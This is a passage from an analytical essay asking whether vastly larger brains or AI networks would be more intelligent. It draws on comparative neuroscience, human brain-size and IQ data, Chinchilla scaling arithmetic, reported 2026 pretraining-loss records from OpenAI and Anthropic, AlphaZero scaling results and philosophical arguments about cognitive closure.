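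Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the high figures to tiny samples, since the earlier minke team counted at most 215 neurons per brain. This criticism is fair because neuron density varies across the cortex. But counting 200 cells should produce a random error of only about 7%, so small samples alone don't explain a fourfold gap. The low count fits the pattern in other mammals much better, and individual variation is unlikely to explain the difference. Counting one whale's brain by both methods would be more convincing than either argument.

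### Wires and delays

Extra brain tissue adds relatively few neurons in large animals, partly because their neurons are bigger. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 3,661 neurons in each milligram of the elephant's cortical grey matter, compared with 21,450 in a person's. They estimated that an elephant's cortical neurons, including their branches, are 10 to 40 times larger than those of other mammals. Nearly half the weight of the elephant's cortex is white matter, the insulated fibres that connect distant regions.

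Signal delay makes the wiring problem worse. In an insulated nerve fibre, signal speed rises roughly in proportion to thickness. If a brain doubles in length, width and height, its signals have twice as far to go, so a long fibre has to be twice as thick to deliver them in the same time. The fibre is then twice as long with four times the cross-section, so it fills eight times the space. The brain's volume has also grown eightfold, so it has room for only as many long fibres as before, though it may have many more neurons to connect. A bigger brain must therefore have sparser long-range connections, slower ones, or both.

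Machines avoid much of this problem, because signals travel far faster in glass fibre than in nerves, and a thicker fibre wouldn't speed them up. The elephant is a good reason not to measure intelligence by weight, but it gives us little reason to doubt giant machines.

### Primates and crows

Comparing intelligence across species requires tests that don't simply reward animals for having suitable paws or eyesight. Deaner et al. (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others*, pooled primate studies from nine kinds of experiment and looked for groups that did consistently well. No genus did especially well in just one kind of experiment, but some did better overall, and the great apes did best.

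The following year Robert Deaner and colleagues checked eight measures of brain size against those results. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, the sizes of the whole brain and of the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, predicted performance well, but measures that corrected for body size did not. This was a surprise because biologists had assumed that a large body needs a large brain just to run it. Deaner thought some correction was probably still necessary, because otherwise elephants and whales ought to be cleverer than people.

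A larger comparison, by Evan MacLean and colleagues in 2014, tested 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes the two tasks. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched someone move it and had to resist searching the old spot. In the other, it learned to take food from the side of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of bumping into the front. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success.

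MacLean's team presented this as evidence about the evolution of self-control, but the tasks only require an animal to stop a movement. Giving up a small reward now for a larger one later is much harder. The result also depends heavily on monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) points out that the link with brain size was statistically significant among monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not among the other mammals (p = 0.71).

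The original sample included very few birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports later tests of more birds, in which these three species did about as well as great apes on the tube task. A raven's brain weighs around 15 grams, about a thirtieth of a chimpanzee's. Birds get more from a small brain because their neurons are small and tightly packed, which also keeps the connections between them short. The raven's forebrain has about 1.2 billion neurons, not far below the 1.7 billion in the cortex of a rhesus monkey, whose brain weighs six times as much.

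But density explains only part of the birds' success, because ravens still have far fewer neurons than the apes they match. Either their neurons are better organised for these tasks, or the tasks are too easy to separate a good brain from a better one. Both are probably true to some extent.

### Bigger brains among people

Comparing people with one another removes most of the differences in brain design. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), the largest review of the evidence, combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people whose brains had been scanned. The correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the team reran the analysis with many different choices of data and method, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37.

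A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ scores. Brain volumes typically differ from the average by about 10%, and IQ scores by 15 points. Someone whose brain is 10% larger than average would have an expected IQ of 103.6, compared with the average of 100. If you picked two people at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher IQ about 58% of the time.

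Better tests seem to give somewhat higher correlations between brain size and intelligence. Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) used a short reasoning test and found a correlation of 0.19 in 13,608 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combined four tests into a single measure of general ability, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports the resulting correlation as 0.276 in 18,426 people.

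None of this shows that the extra volume causes the higher scores. Good nutrition in childhood, for example, could increase both. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, yet the average difference in intelligence is very small or zero. If volume had the same effect between the sexes as it appears to have between individuals, men would score three or four points higher. Something about how women's brains are organised evidently compensates for their smaller volume.

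### Chimpanzees and toddlers

The comparison between people and chimpanzees has influenced thinking about AI more than any other. A human brain weighs a little over three times as much as a chimpanzee's, and its cortex has two to three times as many neurons. People have developed language, science and nuclear weapons, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks for catching termites. This change took only a few million years, which Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, calls an intuitively compelling argument that AI might improve just as abruptly. If tripling the size of a brain can make this much difference, the effect of making it a million times larger seems almost impossible to imagine.

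In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues looked at how children's abilities differ from those of other apes before schooling widens the gap. They gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* summarises their results: the children and chimpanzees performed very similarly on problems about the physical world, but the children did far better on social ones, such as learning from a demonstration and working out what another individual is trying to do.

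By that age a child's brain has reached roughly four fifths of its adult size, so it is already more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's. If a larger brain simply improved general problem-solving ability, the children should have done better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too. But the comparison calls for caution, because the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average and had much more experience of handling objects. The experimenters were also human, which may have helped the children on the social tests.

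The tests may also be too coarse. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes but got largely comparable results. Tests that barely separate macaques from chimpanzees may also miss a real difference between chimpanzees and children, so the tie on physical problems is weaker evidence against the importance of brain size than it first appears.

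### Threshold or culture?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that most of the difference between people and chimpanzees is "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that it lies in how the brain works. Evolution can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an early ancestor's brain had been enough to produce a human, it would probably have happened much sooner. This account gives size a smaller role than the view often attributed to him in these debates, that a slightly larger brain crossed a threshold.

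Yudkowsky does think that size mattered once the design had improved. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with less energy. If more thinking were of little use, brains would then evolve to be smaller and use less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, until they consumed about a fifth of the body's energy. So better designs must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to use so much more of it that they spend more in total. This is a good argument that the benefits of larger brains outweighed the energy they used. But those benefits are measured in surviving offspring, and as Yudkowsky admits, the argument gives no curve relating size to intelligence.

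The rival explanation is mainly cultural. People copy and teach one another, so each generation can start from what the last one learned. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that our species owes its success much more to this shared knowledge than to individual cleverness. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders starved in the Australian interior in 1861, in country where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers had brains as large as anyone's, but they had not learned how to prepare the local food safely.

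Over the past hundred thousand years, people went from stone tools to landing on the Moon, but bigger brains didn't cause that change. Human brains have not grown noticeably in that time, and Neanderthals may have had larger ones than ours.

A talent for culture might not depend directly on brain size. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a theory that human babies learn from others partly because they can't move about and explore as young chimpanzees can, so they watch their caregivers instead.

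But culture needs brains that can use it. Yudkowsky replies that even if chimpanzees could pass all their skills to one another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Culture may also favour better brains. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans with their more solitary Bornean relatives in zoos, where both live in similar conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, as one would expect if generations of learning from others had selected for individual intelligence. But this is only one pair of species, and they could differ for other reasons.

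Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that people pulled far ahead of other apes but doubts that AI must do the same. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, which for most of their history put little pressure on them to become good at science or at accumulating knowledge. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that the benefits of culture came too slowly for evolution to favor it. Engineers deliberately look for useful abilities, so they should find the simple improvements early and progress should be smoother. This weakens the analogy, but a jump is still possible because engineers can miss simple improvements too. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

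How much a giant artificial brain would gain from its size depends largely on whether the human advantage can be repeated. If our ancestors crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, a machine trained on human writing has already crossed it and can't gain the same benefit again by growing. Yudkowsky counters that people may be only just past the threshold, because they pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, while machines could copy skills outright. He also concedes that the first small amount of sharing might have brought most of the benefit, and nobody has a way to measure how much is left.

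### From a factor of three to a factor of a million

The step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human one multiplied its weight by about 3.25. Reaching a million times the size of the human brain would take almost twelve more such steps, and reaching a billion times would take nearly eighteen. Biology provides one example of such a step, in which the brain's design and the use of culture also changed. The only possible examples of what lies above the human level are pilot whales and other whales, which may have more cortical neurons than people, and they are not encouraging.

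Human brains vary too little in size for IQ data to show how much a vastly larger brain would gain. If we assume, generously, that the whole correlation between brain size and IQ is causal, a brain 10% larger adds 3.6 points. Further growth might add 3.6 points for every 10% of today's average volume, or 3.6 points for each 10% increase over the previous size, in which case the gains slow down as the brain grows. For a brain 20% larger than average, the first rule adds 7.2 points and the second 6.9, a tiny difference compared with the ordinary spread of scores. For a brain a million times larger, the first adds 36 million points and the second about 520.

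Neither answer is meaningful as an IQ. A third rule, in which the gains stop at twice the present size, would fit the same people just as well. The evidence from biology makes it reasonable to expect some benefit from modestly enlarging a brain of the same design, provided that wiring and delay don't cancel it, but we can't use that evidence to choose between these rules for larger increases. Engineers have enlarged artificial networks by many powers of ten while keeping much of the design the same, so they can study the effects of size over a far wider range.

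## Do bigger artificial networks make cleverer machines?

Most research on how size affects artificial networks concerns language models. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, these models learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. Developers then measure their prediction error, called the pretraining loss, on text the models have not seen.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates how to calculate a model's loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate" and drops the minus sign, then does the same for every other token in the test and averages the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and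 a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity. The loss measures only prediction, so a model with a low loss may still be bad at a given job.

### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how the loss falls as a network gets more parameters, data or computing power. The best-known one dates from 2022, when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described more than 400 networks that they had trained at DeepMind. The networks had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. The team fitted their losses with

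L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. Someone who really likes chocolate may also really like cheese. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen a limited amount of text.

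Before 2022, developers had mostly made networks larger without giving them more text. They were following advice from 2020 research that anyone with ten times the computing budget should make the network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's team concluded that size and data should grow together, hence the rule of about 20 tokens for every parameter. To test this, they trained a network called Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests, and also beat a 530-billion-parameter network from Microsoft and Nvidia, because the larger networks had been trained on too little text.

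Suppose Chinchilla had a million times as many parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted constants as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28, and DeepMind estimated E at about 1.69. Since 1,000,000^0.34 is about 110, the size term would be about 110 times smaller, while the other two terms would stay the same.

| Network | Size term | Data term | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
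|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| A million times the parameters, same text | 0.001 | 0.163 | 1.85 | 15.7% |
| A million times the parameters and the text | 0.001 | 0.003 | 1.69 | 18.4% |

By this formula, making Chinchilla a million times larger reduces its loss by about 4%, and training the original on about 12 times as much text would reduce it by the same amount. Increasing both the network and its training text a million-fold brings the loss almost to the lowest value the formula allows, but this would require 1.4 × 10^18 tokens, thousands of times more text than people have published. A machine with the computing power of a million brains would need about 19 million years to train this network.

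These results are arithmetic and shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the enlarged network would be more than four million times the size of the largest one used in the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula predicts the losses of bigger training runs from smaller ones, and found that the predictions got worse as the gap in computing power grew. The floor, E, is also uncertain because it is just the constant that made the curve fit best.

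Even if the 4% were right, it would be hard to tell whether it is a little or a lot. Most tokens are easy to predict. In a page of mathematics, grammar and earlier lines determine nearly all the symbols, and only a few depend on having the idea. A fall of 0.01 in the average loss over a thousand tokens totals 10. If all of that came from one token, its probability would have risen by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A small change in the average could therefore come from slightly better punctuation everywhere or from one insight that the smaller network would almost never have produced.

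### OpenAI's record

Companies used to keep the losses of their best models secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of these losses back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He argued that AI progress comes mainly from training better predictors, and that the many other techniques harness the intelligence this produces. He wanted developers to use loss as a measure when agreeing on safety limits.

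OpenAI tested its models on its own internal code, because a network that has memorised a public text can get a low loss on it. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on an OpenAI discussion of that model, quotes a speaker who calls the company's codebase "a very good held out", meaning a test text that can't have been in the model's training data.

*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the figures, starting at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 reached about 0.91 and could usefully reason by writing out its steps. Large advances in computer security and mathematics came below 0.8, and at about 0.76 a model began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki recalled that soon after OpenAI switched to a model at that level, solutions to old problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread.

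This change is surprisingly small when converted back to probabilities. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the model that solved open problems gave it 47%. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further abilities that change the field at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

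He also concedes that nobody knows how low the loss can go. This matters for a million-fold larger brain because the floor determines how much is left to learn. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.3, a great deal is left. If it is 0.65, little is left, although small improvements near the floor might then correspond to large jumps in ability.

### The acceleration of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, analysed OpenAI's figures two days after they came out. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After a break in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. They fitted these lines to the models OpenAI had released and left out an internal one. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models after the break,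 and METR's plausible range is about 4 to 10.

The Chinchilla formula gives no reason to expect this. Each tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by less than the one before, so improvement should slow if size grows steadily. Something else must have changed, or the measurement is misleading.

One explanation is that OpenAI adopted several years of pretraining research at once, from GPT-5.3 onwards. Its loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the company was improving its models mainly through later training. If researchers were finding better pretraining methods all that time, the loss would drop steeply for a while once OpenAI adopted them, then return to a slower trend. Another explanation is that AI systems now do much of the research themselves, which would be a more lasting cause. Both explanations fit the existing data, and only results from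 the next few models can distinguish them. OpenAI's internal model of November 2026 is already at 0.732. If the recent rate holds, the company will reach Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 within about four months of that model. At the old rate, it would take between one and a half and two and a half years.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as doubtful but possible, since OpenAI admits that the test set is small. The same post also points out that from GPT-4o on, OpenAI's models divide text into fewer and longer tokens, which are harder to guess. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o and its successors look worse than they were, and the flat years hide some real progress. The old trend would then be steeper and the acceleration less than sevenfold. But the change in tokens came in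 2024, so it can't explain a fall in 2026.

Anthropic's record is a partial check on OpenAI's, because Anthropic tests on different text. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's published curve shows a loss of 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model that November. Different test texts have different floors, so these losses can't be compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year up to April 2026 and by about 0.043 a year afterwards. Its pace of improvement roughly doubled while OpenAI's rose about sevenfold, so OpenAI's speedup in 2026 seems to have been partly specific to that company.

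### Loss and ability

Anthropic published its curve as part of a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

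His evidence compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates how difficult each of many tests is, then gives each model the single ability score that best explains its results on all of them. Like an IQ scale, it has no true zero. Epoch AI anchored its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability index |
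|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet their scores are 22 points apart, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The difference is that OpenAI had trained o3, like o1 before it, by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. At Anthropic, scores also rose without better text prediction: three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

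With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to advance by making the network much larger. The model predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that many people found it disappointing, and Josh You of Epoch AI believed that OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller ones. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI could do better than GPT-4.5 with less training computation by putting more of it into the later stages. Those stages require high-quality data and a lot of testing, which is slow and expensive on a large network, and competitors were gaining ground, so OpenAI didn't simply apply the stages to GPT-4.5.

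The extra size did help. Of the four models in the table, only GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 lacked the long training in reasoning, so they are the fairest pair for judging pretraining, and the larger network scored 10 points higher. Reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining, which Raschka describes as giving a model the knowledge that later training lets it use. Anthropic's 2026 models improved on both measures between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, with the loss falling from 0.250 to 0.237 and the index rising from 169.9 to 179.4. Later training improved over the same months, so we can't tell from those figures how much of the rise came from better prediction.

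Test scores are hard to predict from loss even without reinforcement learning. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. Calculating a score takes several steps, and each one weakens the statistical relationship with scale. The last and crudest step marks a question right or wrong according to whether the model rated the correct option above the others. A model can therefore get steadily better at a question without scoring a point, and then score it after a tiny further improvement.

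### Does progress come from size at all?

The amount of computing used to train the best models has become a poor guide to their ability. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including those that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took far less. Colossus 2 could do 10^26 FLOP in about a day, by the estimates in the second section. Kaplan attributes this to better methods, which he says have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. He thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

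McCandlish's figure covers only the final training run. Anthropic and its competitors also spend large amounts of computing power on experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, and Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company with a million brain-equivalents of computing power therefore gets much of its advantage from scale by trying thousands of ideas on small networks, which helps the laboratory's research, rather than by building one enormous network.

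A company can also use more computing power to let a network of fixed size think for longer. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundred times more computing per question raised the score on a difficult school mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Extra reinforcement learning raised it only half as steeply, so the same improvement would take roughly ten thousand times more computing that way. A million-fold increase in computing power would allow a good deal of either, though each additional step takes a multiple of the computing needed for the last.

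These methods also work better in some fields than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found an acceleration on three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. All three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reward the model for correct ones. The fourth, an index based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training them for. Epoch AI had only about a year of older results for it, so it could have missed a modest acceleration. Still, a giant network trained in this way might improve quickly at proving theorems but slowly at giving advice, which nobody can check automatically.

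### How small gains lengthen tasks

A slight improvement in accuracy can make a large difference when a task has many steps. Suppose a machine gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. It completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. At 99% accuracy per step, a machine has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9% the task can be 693 steps long, and at 99.99% it can be 6,931. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it lets the machine take on a task ten times as long with the same chance of success, such as a day's work instead of an hour's.

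To see whether size helps with this, Sinha's team tested how well models carry out a plan when they don't have to make one. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, and at every turn named some of the words. The model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total, which requires no knowledge or ingenuity. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when the smaller models were perfectly accurate on single turns.

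The formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, and neither assumption is quite true. In the experiments, a model became more likely to make a mistake when its input included its earlier mistakes. Enlarging the network did not prevent this, but training models to reason before answering did. But a programming agent that runs its code and finds an error can fix it, so one mistake needn't end the task.

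AI agents have nonetheless become able to complete longer real tasks, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to METR's measurements, which Cornelißen summarises, the length of task that agents complete half the time has recently doubled every 3.6 months, or grown about tenfold a year. If the formula held exactly, the chance of error at each step would also be falling tenfold every year.

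The same relationship suggests a rough answer for a network with a million times as many parameters, if we assume for illustration that its error rate per step falls by a factor of 110, as the size term in the Chinchilla formula does. A machine that could manage 69 steps would then manage about 7,600. Task length would grow 110-fold while the loss improved by 4%, and both gains are far smaller than the million-fold increase in size. No experiment shows that errors fall in this proportion, and a slightly different exponent would change the result a great deal.

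The tasks a machine can complete are shorter still if it must be more reliable. A machine that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task, but it has a 99% chance only if the task is ten steps or shorter. Cornelißen gives a practical example in SWE-CoWork, a test of coding agents from November 2026. The best agents passed almost two thirds of the individual checks but solved only 8 of the 101 tasks completely.

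### A million-fold advantage in a board game

Games give a cleaner measure of how a larger brain fares against a smaller one, since one side wins and the other loses. Loss and test scores are of little use for this. Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros studied such contests in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns a game by playing against itself. They trained versions of many sizes on two simple games, Connect Four and Pentago, and made them play one another.

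When the players had enough training, strength rose as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.88 in both games. The odds that a player with N₁ parameters beats one with N₂ are therefore

(N₁ / N₂)^0.88 to 1.

A player twice as large as its opponent wins about 65% of the time, and one ten times as large wins 88%. If it were a million times as large, its odds of winning would be about 190,000 to 1. That is a difference of about 2,100 points on the Elo scale that chess players use, roughly the gap between a world champion and someone who has recently learned the rules. If it were a billion times as large, its odds would be about 80 million to 1.

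In both games, strength does grow almost in proportion to size, as Kurzweil and Son assume intelligence will, but this can't continue. Mathematicians and programmers have worked out perfect play for both, and the first player can always force a win. Once a network plays perfectly, a larger one can't play better, just as no machine can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child. Even a perfect network will lose every time it moves second against a perfect opponent. The experiments covered a much smaller range of sizes than a million to one, so this limit would take effect long before the odds reached 190,000 to 1.

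Whether a giant brain could dominate people as completely as the formula suggests depends on how much better than humans it is possible to perform. In chess and Go, much better play was possible, and programs now beat every human player. Extra intelligence makes little difference in noughts and crosses, and the same may be true of some parts of life, where luck or missing information decides the outcome.

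A larger network can also perform worse, even well below the ceiling. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that in some other board games, larger networks stopped improving or played worse. The cause seems to be how often different positions occur in training. A few are very common and most are rare, and the network learns the common ones first. In most games the common positions are early ones, which affect the rest of the game. In the games where scaling failed, the most common positions also included late ones, where the result was often already settled. The larger networks became better at those and worse at the openings. A more varied set of training positions might fix this, but the fault shows that a larger network improves at whatever its training emphasises, which may not be what its makers wanted.

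### Strong and weak at once

The abilities of current models are extremely uneven. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet they still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. A single measure such as loss, an index or a rating hides this unevenness and makes it easy to imagine that a bigger machine would be better at everything.

For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people can answer easily, starting from ones that at least one model had got wrong. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered between 96% and 98% correctly at the first attempt. The same five averaged 86% when a question counted as passed only if the model answered it correctly every time, over repeated attempts and slightly altered versions.

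The formula for long tasks predicts much of the drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has an 86% chance of being right five times in a row. Because the team built the exam from known failures, these rates overstate how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use. They are better evidence of where the weaknesses lie, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Letting a model reason for longer helped far less with those than with questions about text. More reasoning can't recover a detail the model missed in the image, so a machine could be better at mathematics than any living person and still miscount objects in a photograph.

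## Would it have thoughts that no person could follow?

A machine that miscounts the objects in a photograph could still have other thoughts that nobody can follow. To meet the first condition for a new kind of actor, those thoughts must be beyond the reach of any number of people, however long they work. Much of what a giant machine did would be hard to follow but would not meet that condition. If it ran a million copies of a human-like mind, a million people could follow it by taking one copy each. If it ran one such mind a million times faster, a person would need about 2,700 years to work through a day of its thinking, but a person could follow each step, and successive generations could share the work.

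Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which thinks better and not just faster, is a stronger candidate for having thoughts no person could follow. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes his distinction between a mind's direct reach, the tasks it can do as it stands, and its indirect reach, the tasks it could do by first building another mind. People have some indirect reach because they can build machines to do what they can't do themselves, but building a machine that understands something doesn't make its builders understand it.

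### Minds closed to some ideas

The usual argument that a giant machine's thoughts would differ in kind from ours starts with animals and language. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned about 125 signs in under four years but never combined them with anything like grammar. His longest string, of 16 signs, mostly repeated a request for an orange. Another century of lessons probably wouldn't have helped him, and working with a thousand other chimpanzees certainly wouldn't have. If people were to the machine as Nim was to us, no person could follow its thoughts.

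The comparison shows that some less capable minds can't follow our thoughts, but it can't show that a more capable mind would have thoughts we couldn't follow. The fact that nobody has named an idea beyond human understanding is weak evidence that there are none, since a chimpanzee couldn't have named grammar.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn defined a mind as cognitively closed to a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. Monkeys can understand some things that rats can't, and we can understand some things that monkeys can't, such as electrons. Electrons are real even though monkeys can't conceive of them, so there could also be real things that we can't conceive of. McGinn thought that we have no guarantee that our minds can understand everything, and that we should not expect them to.

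McGinn illustrated this with an imaginary mind that can only form ideas by copying what it has perceived. It could see iron rust and wonder why, but it could never arrive at the idea of an atom. He believed that people are in the same position with consciousness. When we look inward, we find experiences, but not whatever connects them to the brain. He also argued that a full theory of that connection would have to tell us what echolocation is like for a bat, a concept he thought we can't form because we don't have the experience.

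McGinn's own history of the subject gives a reason to doubt closure. The 17th-century philosopher John Locke thought people could never have a true science of matter, because their ideas of matter came from their senses. Physicists later used instruments and mathematics to learn far more about matter than the senses could reveal. So feeling permanently baffled is poor evidence of closure, and McGinn granted that even a long record of failure is suggestive but not conclusive.

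Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn conflates having a true theory with having the sense of grasping it. People can fully understand a false theory, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth. They may also have a true theory without the sense of grasping it. Quantum mechanics is arguably a mild example, since physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions but still disagree about what it means. A giant machine might therefore give people many true theories that none of them could make sense of.

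### Deutsch's argument that nothing is closed to us

David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, denies that any such barrier exists above us. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he responded to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The forum discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes the passage, and Deutsch explained his reasoning more fully in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *David Deutsch*.

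He begins with hardware, arguing that a human brain can run any program that a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory. People can extend both, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper and now do with computers. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

Deutsch argues that if a superior mind had some organ for concepts that we lack, that organ could only be another computer, and it would have to communicate with the rest of the mind by signals. Engineers could build a device that computed the same signals and connect it to a human brain. Deutsch also rejects the claim that some truths are closed to us however much equipment we add. He considers it no better than an appeal to the supernatural, because people could make the same claim about anything and never have to support it.

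His conclusion, explanatory universality, is that any mind that can create explanations can understand whatever can be understood, given time and memory. He applies this even to apes, guessing that someone could install a human mind in an ape's brain by altering it neuron by neuron, although he thinks doing so would be highly immoral. He doesn't think undecidable mathematics is an exception either. If the laws of physics contained a function that no program could evaluate, physicists could still write it down as f(x), study its properties and understand the law, though they would be unable to make some predictions.

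The argument depends on setting speed and memory aside, and for a person facing a giant machine these are most of the problem. Suppose people tried to follow one second of a million-brain machine's work with pencils, at one operation a second each. The machine does 10^21 operations in that second. If all eight billion people alive shared the work and never slept, they would need

10^21 / (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.25 × 10^11 seconds,

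or about 4,000 years. For a machine equal to a billion brains they would need 4 million years. Deutsch could accept these figures, since he grants that there are problems people couldn't solve by hand within the age of the universe.

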